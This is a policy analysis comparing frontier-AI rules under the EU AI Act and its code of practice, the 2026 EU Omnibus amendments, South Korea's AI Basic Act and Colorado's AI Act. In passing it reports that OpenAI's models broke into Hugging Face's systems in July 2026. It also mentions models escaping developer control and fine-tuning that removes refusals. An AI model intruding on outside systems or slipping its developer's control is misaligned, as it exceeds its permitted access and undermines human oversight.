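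Modified models matter more for safety because thousands of companies fine-tune models that somebody else trained. The Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted by PYMNTS). Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. According to Freshfields, if the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The test applies only to companies other than the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a model changed by its original developer remains the same model with the same provider, however large the change.

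For Talvik's model, a modifier would need to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider. Anyone with that much computation available could train a model with systemic risk from scratch, so the rule will hardly ever apply to a frontier model. When it does, the new provider's duties would cover only the modification. The rule protects small businesses, but it also leaves a gap, because someone who fine-tunes a downloadable model to stop it refusing dangerous requests needs only a tiny fraction of that computation and would normally not become a provider.

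The code covers part of this gap through its requirements for the original developer. Talvik's safeguards have to be robust against fine-tuning attacks, given how it distributes the model, so it must consider before release what others could do with the weights. The Commission also describes the one-third figure as indicative, which leaves it room to pursue a modifier that used less compute than that but greatly increased the risk. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a company that relied on the Commission's published test would still have a good argument against enforcement.

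### Safety rules outside the statute

The main advantage of this method is the detail it produced. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the code specifies an attacker, a budget and a list of controls. Parliament and 27 governments would have been unlikely to agree on the same list in a trilogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

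Interpretation has also moved faster than legislation could, with two steps in 2026 that needed no vote. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office used the meeting to limit "marginal risk" clauses, which are clauses in a developer's framework that let it accept a risk because rival models already pose it. The office would allow them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Three months later, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report with a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility inside a company.

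The drawback is that officials can loosen the code as easily as they tightened it. The AI Office may propose a streamlined process for its regular reviews and updates of the code. Under pressure from industry or the US government, a future Commission could drop outside evaluators from the code or interpret its exceptions generously, without asking Parliament. The Commission's behaviour in July 2025 suggests that this risk is real, because it held firm on the statutory deadlines but was prepared to negotiate the deadlines in the code.

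The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, next to cyberattacks and bioweapons. The third draft moved it, along with other harms to fundamental rights, to an optional list. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. The experts drafting the code partly gave way. In the final text, signatories have to look for risks to fundamental rights, with discrimination, privacy and democratic processes among the examples. They can conclude that none of these is systemic, but they must always assess the four compulsory risks. The change did little damage to the code's coverage of catastrophic risk, since those four remained, but it shows how much the experts could alter in a few months.

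Industry had the opposite complaint. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. During the drafting, industry particularly objected to outside evaluation, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who must do it. The final code has the two exceptions described above, and the AI Office may help small companies that struggle to meet the requirement. Several of the code's measures also resemble what large developers were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with commitments and practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. This overlap does not make Meta's objection baseless, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice more easily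 than one it has promised a regulator to follow.

The Commission answers that the code creates no new obligations and only helps providers meet existing ones. If that is right, Article 55 already requires a provider to hold back a model whose risks it cannot reduce, and weakening the code would not remove that duty. If Meta is right, the duty is voluntary and will last only as long as the code includes it. The Commission's reading is more convincing on the general principle, because a duty to "mitigate" would mean little if a company could release the model anyway. Meta's reading is more plausible on specifics such as outside evaluators or the five-day deadline, which a company that had not signed could reasonably contest in court.

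The code's legal form also matters less than it seems for its hardest requirements, because signatories set their own risk tiers and judge their own models against them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups wrote that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. The AI Office does have material to check, including the unredacted reports, the samples and any outside evaluators' findings. Moving the same rules into the statute would protect them from a quiet revision, but the office would still need people able to tell whether a model that a company placed in tier 2 belonged in tier 3.

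## The 2026 Omnibus: what happened when the EU reopened the AI Act

In 2025 the European Commission began a programme of cutting back EU regulation to make European companies more competitive. The AI Act became part of it before most of the Act had taken effect. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council passed them in June 2026. Lawyers call the result the AI Omnibus, after the Brussels term for a bill that amends several laws at once. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more, but did not change the duties on developers of general-purpose models or the date on which the Commission could start enforcing them.

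### The letters asking for a pause

Companies began to campaign for a delay in the summer of 2025, when the code of practice was overdue. On 1 July a group of tech executives, founders and investors asked the EU to pause the Act until the law was clearer. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), they cited Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, who had warned that Europe could fall behind if the roll-out continued under these conditions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the heads of more than 30 startups had signed a letter that week, probably the same appeal, calling the legislation a "rushed ticking time bomb".

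A better-known letter, "Stop the Clock", followed on 3 July. In it, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives at the letter's release, and the list on the coalition's website has since grown to 58 names. They include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, as well as the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Only a few of the signatories run companies that develop large models, notably Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

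The signatories asked for the delay to cover both the high-risk obligations due in August 2026 and the general-purpose model obligations due within the month, for which, they pointed out, the code had still not appeared. This was an odd request for most of them, because the chapter on general-purpose models puts no duties on companies that only use AI. A manufacturer that builds another company's model into its products benefits from Article 53, which entitles it to information about that model.

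The Commission published the code a week later. It would not consider a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The law firm King & Spalding said enforcement of the model duties would begin in August 2026 for new models and a year later for those already on the market. But the Commission did not rule out delaying other parts of the Act. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, would decide by the end of August whether to pause implementation if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*.

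### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and the Council of the EU circulated the text the next day. Three consultations that spring had drawn 718 responses, and a call for evidence in the autumn drew another 513. The Commission's stated reason for delaying the high-risk rules was that governments were late in designating the authorities that would enforce them and the bodies that would assess products, and that the European standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist yet. It therefore proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards or other support tools were available.

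It did not extend this reasoning to general-purpose models. It described the duties on those models as "already applicable" and listed the code of practice among the measures that had made the Act clearer.

The Commission presented the package as minor. It called the amendments "technical in nature", carried out no impact assessment, and estimated they would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. It also assured legislators that the changes would not affect which AI systems the Act covered. Its most ambitious idea was to give the AI Office control over many more AI products, and Agence Europe reported the proposal mainly as a centralising measure.

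### How a narrow amendment became a wider one

Parliament and the Council can each amend a Commission proposal before they agree on a common version, so a bill to move one deadline lets both try to change other articles of the same law. Members who badly want the new deadline have a reason to accept someone else's addition in return for votes. Legislatures reopen narrow laws too, as New York did with its frontier-only act.

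During negotiations in the Council of the EU, Spain proposed adding a ban to Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. Belgium wrote in a Council document that it supported the aim but did not want the Omnibus delayed, and that it was waiting for the Council's legal service to say whether the ban could be included.

Parliament also wanted a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation into the platform X over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot. The final version, in the Council of the EU's copy of the regulation, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system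 lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. Providers may still develop the underlying capability.

This ban is firmer than Article 55's general duty to mitigate because it bars a provider from releasing a system without adequate safeguards against a specific misuse. Legislators agreed on it within months, partly because hardly anyone would defend the products it targeted.

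Legislators made other additions to the Commission's proposal that reduced the Act's reach. They took machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is used to decide whether AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Manufacturers obtained a change in coverage that the Commission had said it was not seeking.

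Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to drop companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and to make governments responsible for promoting such knowledge instead. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the legislators kept a weaker duty, requiring companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Providers must still register systems that they have exempted from the high-risk category, but with less information.

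Parliament proposed requiring national authorities to consider competitiveness and innovation whenever they enforced the Act, but the final regulation contains no such clause. A lobbying paper filed in the German Bundestag's register, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, had asked negotiators to keep the clause and extend it to the AI Office, where it would have affected the supervision of frontier developers.

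### The final dates

Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but they disagreed about the list of products covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq. A Council of the EU table comparing the institutions' texts shows that they had a draft agreement by 8 May. Parliament adopted it on 16 June (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)) and the Council on 29 June. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the date of entry into force as 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply.

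| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
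| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties, for new models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The legislators set fixed dates for the high-risk rules instead of waiting for standards to be ready, so companies know when their duties begin even if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the EU has only given itself more time. Her criticism is fair for most of those requirements, which will take effect largely unchanged in December 2027, but it understates the changes to the AI Office.

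### What changed for frontier models

The Omnibus amended only one provision in Articles 51 to 56, the rules for general-purpose models. It changed Article 56(6) to remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act. The legislators considered such approval unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result. The compute threshold, the Commission's power to change it by delegated act, the duty to mitigate systemic risk and the incident rules stayed the same.

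The Omnibus also changed other articles that affect the same companies. A company that supplies a model for use in someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus adds this duty to the list of duties that carry fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the duty, but suppliers of free and open-source general-purpose models are not.

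The biggest change gives the AI Office exclusive competence over any AI system whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* described the original proposal as covering only cases where the same provider had developed both the model and the system. A developer might have avoided that rule by putting its products in a subsidiary. The office is also responsible for AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act regulates.

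Suppose Google builds a CV-screening tool on its own Gemini model. The AI Office supervises Google as the tool's provider, while a national authority supervises an employer that uses it. If a German software company builds the same tool on Gemini, a national authority supervises both the company and the employer. The AI Office's competence has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. National authorities therefore supervise a system that helps run a power grid, although the Commission supervises the model inside it.

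The AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises let it enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain how a system works. The office can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines. If a company still does not cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers apply to systems, and the legislators left the Commission's separate powers over models unchanged. But the regulation lets the office use the information it collects for any purpose under the AI Act, so an inspection of a chatbot could apparently produce evidence for a case about the model behind it.

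The drawback is that the office has more to do. It must respond within four months when a national authority asks it to investigate a product, and it is responsible for testing some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Commission estimated that the proposed new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom would come from other work. Legislators added a requirement that the office have "adequate resources", but this does not override the EU's budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any money. A regulator created for the largest models now also has to deal with hiring tools, the kind of extra work that worries supporters of frontier-only laws.

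### Why the frontier chapter kept its date

The industry lobbying paper in the Bundestag's register asked for a pause of the whole Act, including the rules on general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. It cited Parliament's text in support of two other requests but cited neither Parliament nor the Council for the pause, which suggests that the idea had little backing among the negotiators.

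One possible explanation is that the model duties had already been in force for three months by November 2025, so a delay would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following. But legislators weakened the duty to train staff even though it had applied since February 2025. They could also have left the model duties in place and postponed only the Commission's enforcement powers, which had not yet taken effect.

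The code of practice is a better explanation. The Commission justified the high-risk delay by the lack of standards and national authorities. Neither problem existed for general-purpose models, because providers had a code and the AI Office was already operating. The July 2025 letter had relied on the code's absence, so its argument for pausing the model duties became much weaker when the code came out within a week. Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the letter, later signed the code.

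The small number of companies affected probably also helped the model rules avoid a delay. Airlines, carmakers, banks and retailers in many member states stood to gain from delaying the high-risk rules, but only a few companies, most of them American, would have gained much from delaying the model rules. The dispute that held up the negotiations in April was about regulated products, where European manufacturers had the most at stake. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one because the model rules differed from the high-risk rules in both respects.

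Alarm about new models is the weakest explanation. The Commission had left the chapter unchanged in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council had both adopted the final text before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the regulation's preamble, the legislators explained the new bans at length as a response to the spread of sexual deepfakes, but they gave no comparable account of bioweapons or loss of control. Virkkunen did warn that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports, but that was in August, when enforcement began.

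Time pressure also protected the chapter. If the Omnibus had not been in force by 2 August 2026, companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules it was meant to postpone. Belgium's worry about delay shows that governments knew this, and a fight over frontier models would have put the deadline at risk. With more time, negotiators might have been more willing to reopen the subject. But time pressure does not always keep amendments small. Colorado's legislature also faced a deadline, and it replaced its entire AI act in the same month as the EU deal.

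Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The model rules may soon be tested again, because the Commission is reviewing its digital laws in a "Digital Fitness Check" and companies that dislike the high-risk rules have until December 2027 to ask for further changes. If that leads to a second bill, developers that have been investigated or fined by then will have stronger reasons to ask for changes to the model rules than they had in 2025.

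## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a broad AI law, on 26 December 2024 and amended it on 30 December 2025, before it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it covers hiring tools, deepfakes and the most capable models in one text, but unlike the EU's law, its main purpose is to build up a national AI industry.

### Nineteen bills and one act

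An AI basic bill from 2022 lapsed, and members of the next Assembly had introduced ten new ones by October 2024, according to the law firm Hwawoo's *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* reports that a subcommittee merged the pending bills that November. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts 19 bills in the final text. Members of the ruling party had sponsored five, the opposition twelve, and the two sides together two, so neither party had much reason to block the result.

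The Ministry of Science and ICT writes the detailed rules and enforces the Act. Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, told reporters that more than 80% of its provisions promote industry (ZDNet Korea, *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*, 2026). The amended Act has 46 articles, according to the English list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). The chapter on technology and industry has 17 of them, on subjects such as training data, start-ups, data centres and overseas expansion. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, deal with the duties of AI businesses. The rest define terms, set up bodies such as a strategy council and an AI Safety Institute, or cover ethics principles, administration and penalties. Kim's figure is correct only if it includes every article that does not deal with business duties, but the Act does have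 more articles on promoting industry than on regulating it.

The Act also requires the government to write an AI plan every three years. The first, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), comes from the presidential strategy council and the ministry. Its twelve strategy fields include talent, AI models, regulatory reform, culture and defence, and none has "safety" in its name.

### The safety duty

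Article 32, the Act's frontier provision, applies to AI whose training computation exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree, which the government can issue without a vote in the Assembly. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

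As written, the Act is closer to Article 55 of the EU AI Act than to California's SB 53, because it requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. But it does not list causes of catastrophe such as bioweapons or loss of control, and companies report to the minister, not the public.

Article 32 leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice. The ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. According to the objections of BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the draft would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. The company would have seven days from that report to explain its first response, and 15 days from that report to give the cause, the scale of the damage, the steps it took to remove any remaining risk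 and a plan to prevent a repeat. By comparison, the EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days for the first report.

BSA wanted more time and a narrower definition of an incident, limited to harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage. The draft covered any case in which an AI failure harmed someone's life, physical safety or basic rights, or seriously endangered the public. BSA reasonably objected that the constitution's basic rights include privacy, property and choice of occupation, so companies might have to report fairly minor errors. However, neither definition clearly covers a model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, an event the EU code treats as reportable.

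The draft also made companies that modify a model responsible for it. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the Korean threshold of 10^26, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24, the total exceeds the threshold. If the ministry regards the change as substantial, the second company takes on every duty in Article 32, including for risks from the original training, and the first company has none. Under the EU's guidelines, this modification would fall far short of the one-third test. BSA asked the ministry to define a substantial change and to limit the modifier's duties to the risks it had added, which is roughly the EU's approach.

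### Which models it covers

The statute makes computation the test for Article 32. The government made the test harder to meet when it wrote the decree. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft combined the 10^26 figure with further criteria on technology and risk, which the minister would publish. In the rules as BSA and ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describe them, a model must meet all of these conditions:

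- its cumulative training computation is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it risks having a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

Crossing the threshold is normally enough for a model to be covered in the EU. In South Korea, the model must also meet two other conditions, both of which require judgement. Under the condition about advanced technology, a model could fall outside the rules because competitors had released better ones, even though it was still on sale and no less dangerous than before.

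Kim said in January 2026 that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. According to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026), his vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, described Article 32 in a social media post as preparation for the sudden arrival of superintelligent AI. Ryu said that no such AI, trained with around 10^26 operations, existed yet.

Ryu was probably wrong about the computation. In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained Grok-3 with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. That is an outside estimate, but the margin is large. Kim's version is easier to defend because the ministry could argue that Grok-3 failed one of the other conditions. That argument gets weaker as models improve. By September 2026, the Korean trade press was reporting that people were calling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the first artificial general intelligence,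 and a model with that reputation must count as advanced technology. In August, BSA asked for a delay so that companies would not have to prepare for rules that might change, which suggests that some of its members expected the duty to apply to them.

Article 32 could reach foreign providers because the Act applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign providers must also appoint a local representative. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as companies that meet the criteria.

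### High-impact AI, labels and the public debate

The Act's other main duties depend on what an AI system does. High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists areas including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending. Companies in these areas must plan for risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so and label its output, with a visible or audible notice on anything that people could mistake for reality. A model covered by Article 32 could also be part of a high-impact system, for example if a power company used it to run a grid.

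The ministry interpreted the high-impact category as narrowly as the frontier one. Kim said it covered only systems that work without any human involvement, which excluded software that recommends job applicants or helps a bank officer assess a loan. The only likely example he gave was a self-driving vehicle at level 4 or above, which needs no human driver in the conditions it is built for. The statutory definition names hiring and loan assessments and makes no exception for systems with human involvement. When the Act took effect, the ministry expected only one of its three sets of duties, labelling, to apply to many companies.

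Labelling and the high-impact category also dominated the debate. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reported that start-ups surveyed before the Act took effect worried about labelling, the criteria for high-impact AI and the transparency of training data. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites another survey, in which 98% of 101 start-ups had no system for complying with the Act. Hardly any of them can have been worried about the frontier duty's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The American technology lobby CCIA (2025) opened its comments on the draft decree with transparency, the scope of high-impact AI and impact assessments. Korea JoongAng Daily's report on the day the Act took effect discussed deepfakes, watermarks and fines but not the frontier duty.

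The Ministry of Science and ICT gave the frontier duty little prominence when the Act passed. The summary at the top of its press release, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), mentioned only high-impact and generative AI under the heading of trust. A year later, officials presented the frontier duty as a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although the EU's duties on the largest models had applied since August 2025.

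*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, praised the Act's industrial strategy but called its compute thresholds "blunt". BSA raised far more detailed objections in August 2026, long after the Assembly had voted. Ryu claimed that the safety provisions reflected agreement between the parties on the minimum safeguards necessary. That is plausible, though the parties may have agreed so easily because few people expected the frontier duty to affect anyone.

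### What changed in 2026

The ministry began with a grace period of at least a year, during which it would advise companies and generally not investigate or fine them. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026) lists the exceptions, including fatal accidents and serious human rights violations. The government may extend the period. Even after it ends, companies can expect a corrective order first, then a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) if they ignore it.

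The Assembly's December 2025 amendment reorganised the strategy council, added support for specialists and encouraged public bodies to buy AI products, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). It also provided for groups with poor access to AI to have a say in policy, and the ministry's draft decree of May 2026 included farmers and job seekers among them. The amendment did not strengthen the safety rules. The three whole articles that legislators have added since the original Act, on the cost of using AI products and on research institutes, all promote industry.

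In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to review the Act. BSA, a member, expected the group to consider whether cumulative computation was still the right test for Article 32. Safety rules came up again when legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Four of the sponsors had also sponsored bills that went into the original Act.

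The most important of the nine bills for catastrophic risk, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. His office argued that the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI and lacked adequate safety management for dangerous models, though this understates Article 32. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed that companies define in advance what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another bill would exempt simple AI editing, such as colour correction, from labelling, and another would add worker-management software to the high-impact list. By August none of the nine had got beyond public notice or referral to committee.

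Kim Sung-won introduced his bill about two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, but his stated reason was the broader threat from high-performance models. The government did not want to slow AI development. In September, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, responded to American calls to pace it by writing that slowing down was a different matter for a country trying to catch up than for one in the lead, and that South Korea should accelerate while keeping brakes that work (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"*). Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported that the ministry was revising its guidance on high-impact AI for January 2027. Companies had asked it only about ten times to confirm whether a system was high-impact.

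The budget is a clearer sign of the government's priorities. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party legislator, obtained the ministry's figures for 2027, which 박 (2026) published in October in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. A large gap is normal because computing infrastructure costs much more than safety staff. But 30 billion won is only about $20 million and has to cover far more than frontier models.

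### Carried by promotion, then diluted

The Act's industrial promotion measures probably helped the safety duty in Article 32 become law. Both parties wanted those measures, officials could present the duty as a minor restriction in a law about growth, and lobbyists concentrated on other clauses. The Assembly never voted on the duty separately, so nobody can know whether it would have passed alone. The Act passed nine months before Newsom signed SB 53.

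The government weakened the Act after the vote, using a decree to add the extra conditions. The ministry then declared that no model met them and suspended most enforcement for a year. Its mandate to expand the AI industry gave it obvious reasons for these decisions, although it may also have been cautious simply because the models it would regulate are foreign. However, the 24-hour deadline in the draft notice on incidents is stricter than the EU's, and officials could use the same discretion that let them narrow Article 32 to widen it.

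For now the duty will stay in the broad law. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy council decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The council made an exception for defence and security, which the Basic Act does not cover, and wants separate legislation for them. The grace period will end no earlier than 22 January 2027. The ministry will then have to decide whether it still believes that no model in the world qualifies.

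## Colorado's AI Act and similar bills in Virginia and Texas

The broad AI laws of the EU and South Korea both contain rules for the largest models. Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, had none when Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, so its history is only limited evidence of how such rules would have fared. It shows how a broad, risk-based law fares in an American state. Polis asked legislators to rework the act as he signed it. They postponed it, a leading AI company and the federal government challenged it in court, and the legislature replaced it two years after its passage. In 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and a Texas legislator replaced his own version with a much narrower one.

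### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Such decisions concerned education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

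The act required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the act's more specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Under Colorado's 2024 act, a software firm that sold a large retailer a tool for ranking job applicants had to tell the retailer what kind of data it had trained the tool on, the tool's known limits and how it had tested for discrimination. The firm also had to summarise its high-risk systems on its website. If it learned that the tool had probably discriminated against someone, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

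The retailer had more duties, including a risk management programme based on a recognised standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool. It had to notify applicants before using the tool to help decide about them. If it rejected them, it had to tell them the main reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments under certain conditions.

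The signed act has no catastrophic-risk rules. It contains no compute threshold and no duty concerning weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control, and it never mentions general-purpose models. A developer would have had no extra duties under the act if its model could guide a novice to a working pathogen. The act mentions adversarial testing only as one way to discover a violation. A company that found and fixed a violation this way could use the repair as a defence in court.

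### The model chapter that disappeared in 2024

The bill that Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, introduced in spring 2024 had a section on general-purpose models. The Colorado General Assembly's introduced text would have required their developers, from January 2026, to document their models, inform companies that built on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. These requirements closely copy the four duties in Article 53 of the EU AI Act, and the bill had a similar exemption for free and open-source models whose weights are public. It had no equivalent of Article 55, so it would not have required developers to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The section was removed before the bill reached Governor Polis. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) still covered developers of general-purpose models,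 which suggests that the section survived at least the start of the bargaining.

The legislature also removed a duty to mark AI-generated content and took enforcement power away from district attorneys. But it added rights to an explanation and an appeal after an adverse decision. Legislators strengthened the part of the bill about decisions on individuals while discarding the part about models.

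### Two years of attempted repairs

Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on 1 February 2026, the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin reported. Rodriguez made the first attempt with SB 318 of 2025, which died on 5 May when he asked a Senate committee to postpone it indefinitely, according to Colorado Politics (2025). A Colorado General Assembly summary of what was probably the same bill describes two changes that would have helped model developers. Algorithmic discrimination would have meant only a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, and companies that released a model with open weights would not have counted as developers.

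Rodriguez tried again in a special session that August with SB 4, a bill to replace much of the act with disclosure rules. According to *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, from the business news site The Sum & Substance, he introduced an amendment creating joint and several liability, under which someone harmed by a tool could recover the full damages from either its developer or its deployer. Technology executives warned that AI developers would leave the state. Facing defeat, Rodriguez cut the bill down to a delay, and the act's start moved to 30 June 2026.

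The original act stayed intact because its critics could not agree on a substitute, and only a delay could pass. Polis then convened a working group, which by the spring of 2026 had proposed replacing the duty of care with notice and transparency requirements.

### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to halt the state's AI Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, the company argued that the act would force it to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice.

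The free-speech claim rests on the idea that a model's output is something like the developer's own expression, so a duty to prevent discriminatory results would force the developer to say what the state prefers. The act partly addressed this by disclaiming any obligation that would infringe First Amendment rights. It is unclear how much protection such a clause gives, since a developer would still have to guess which duties it cancelled.

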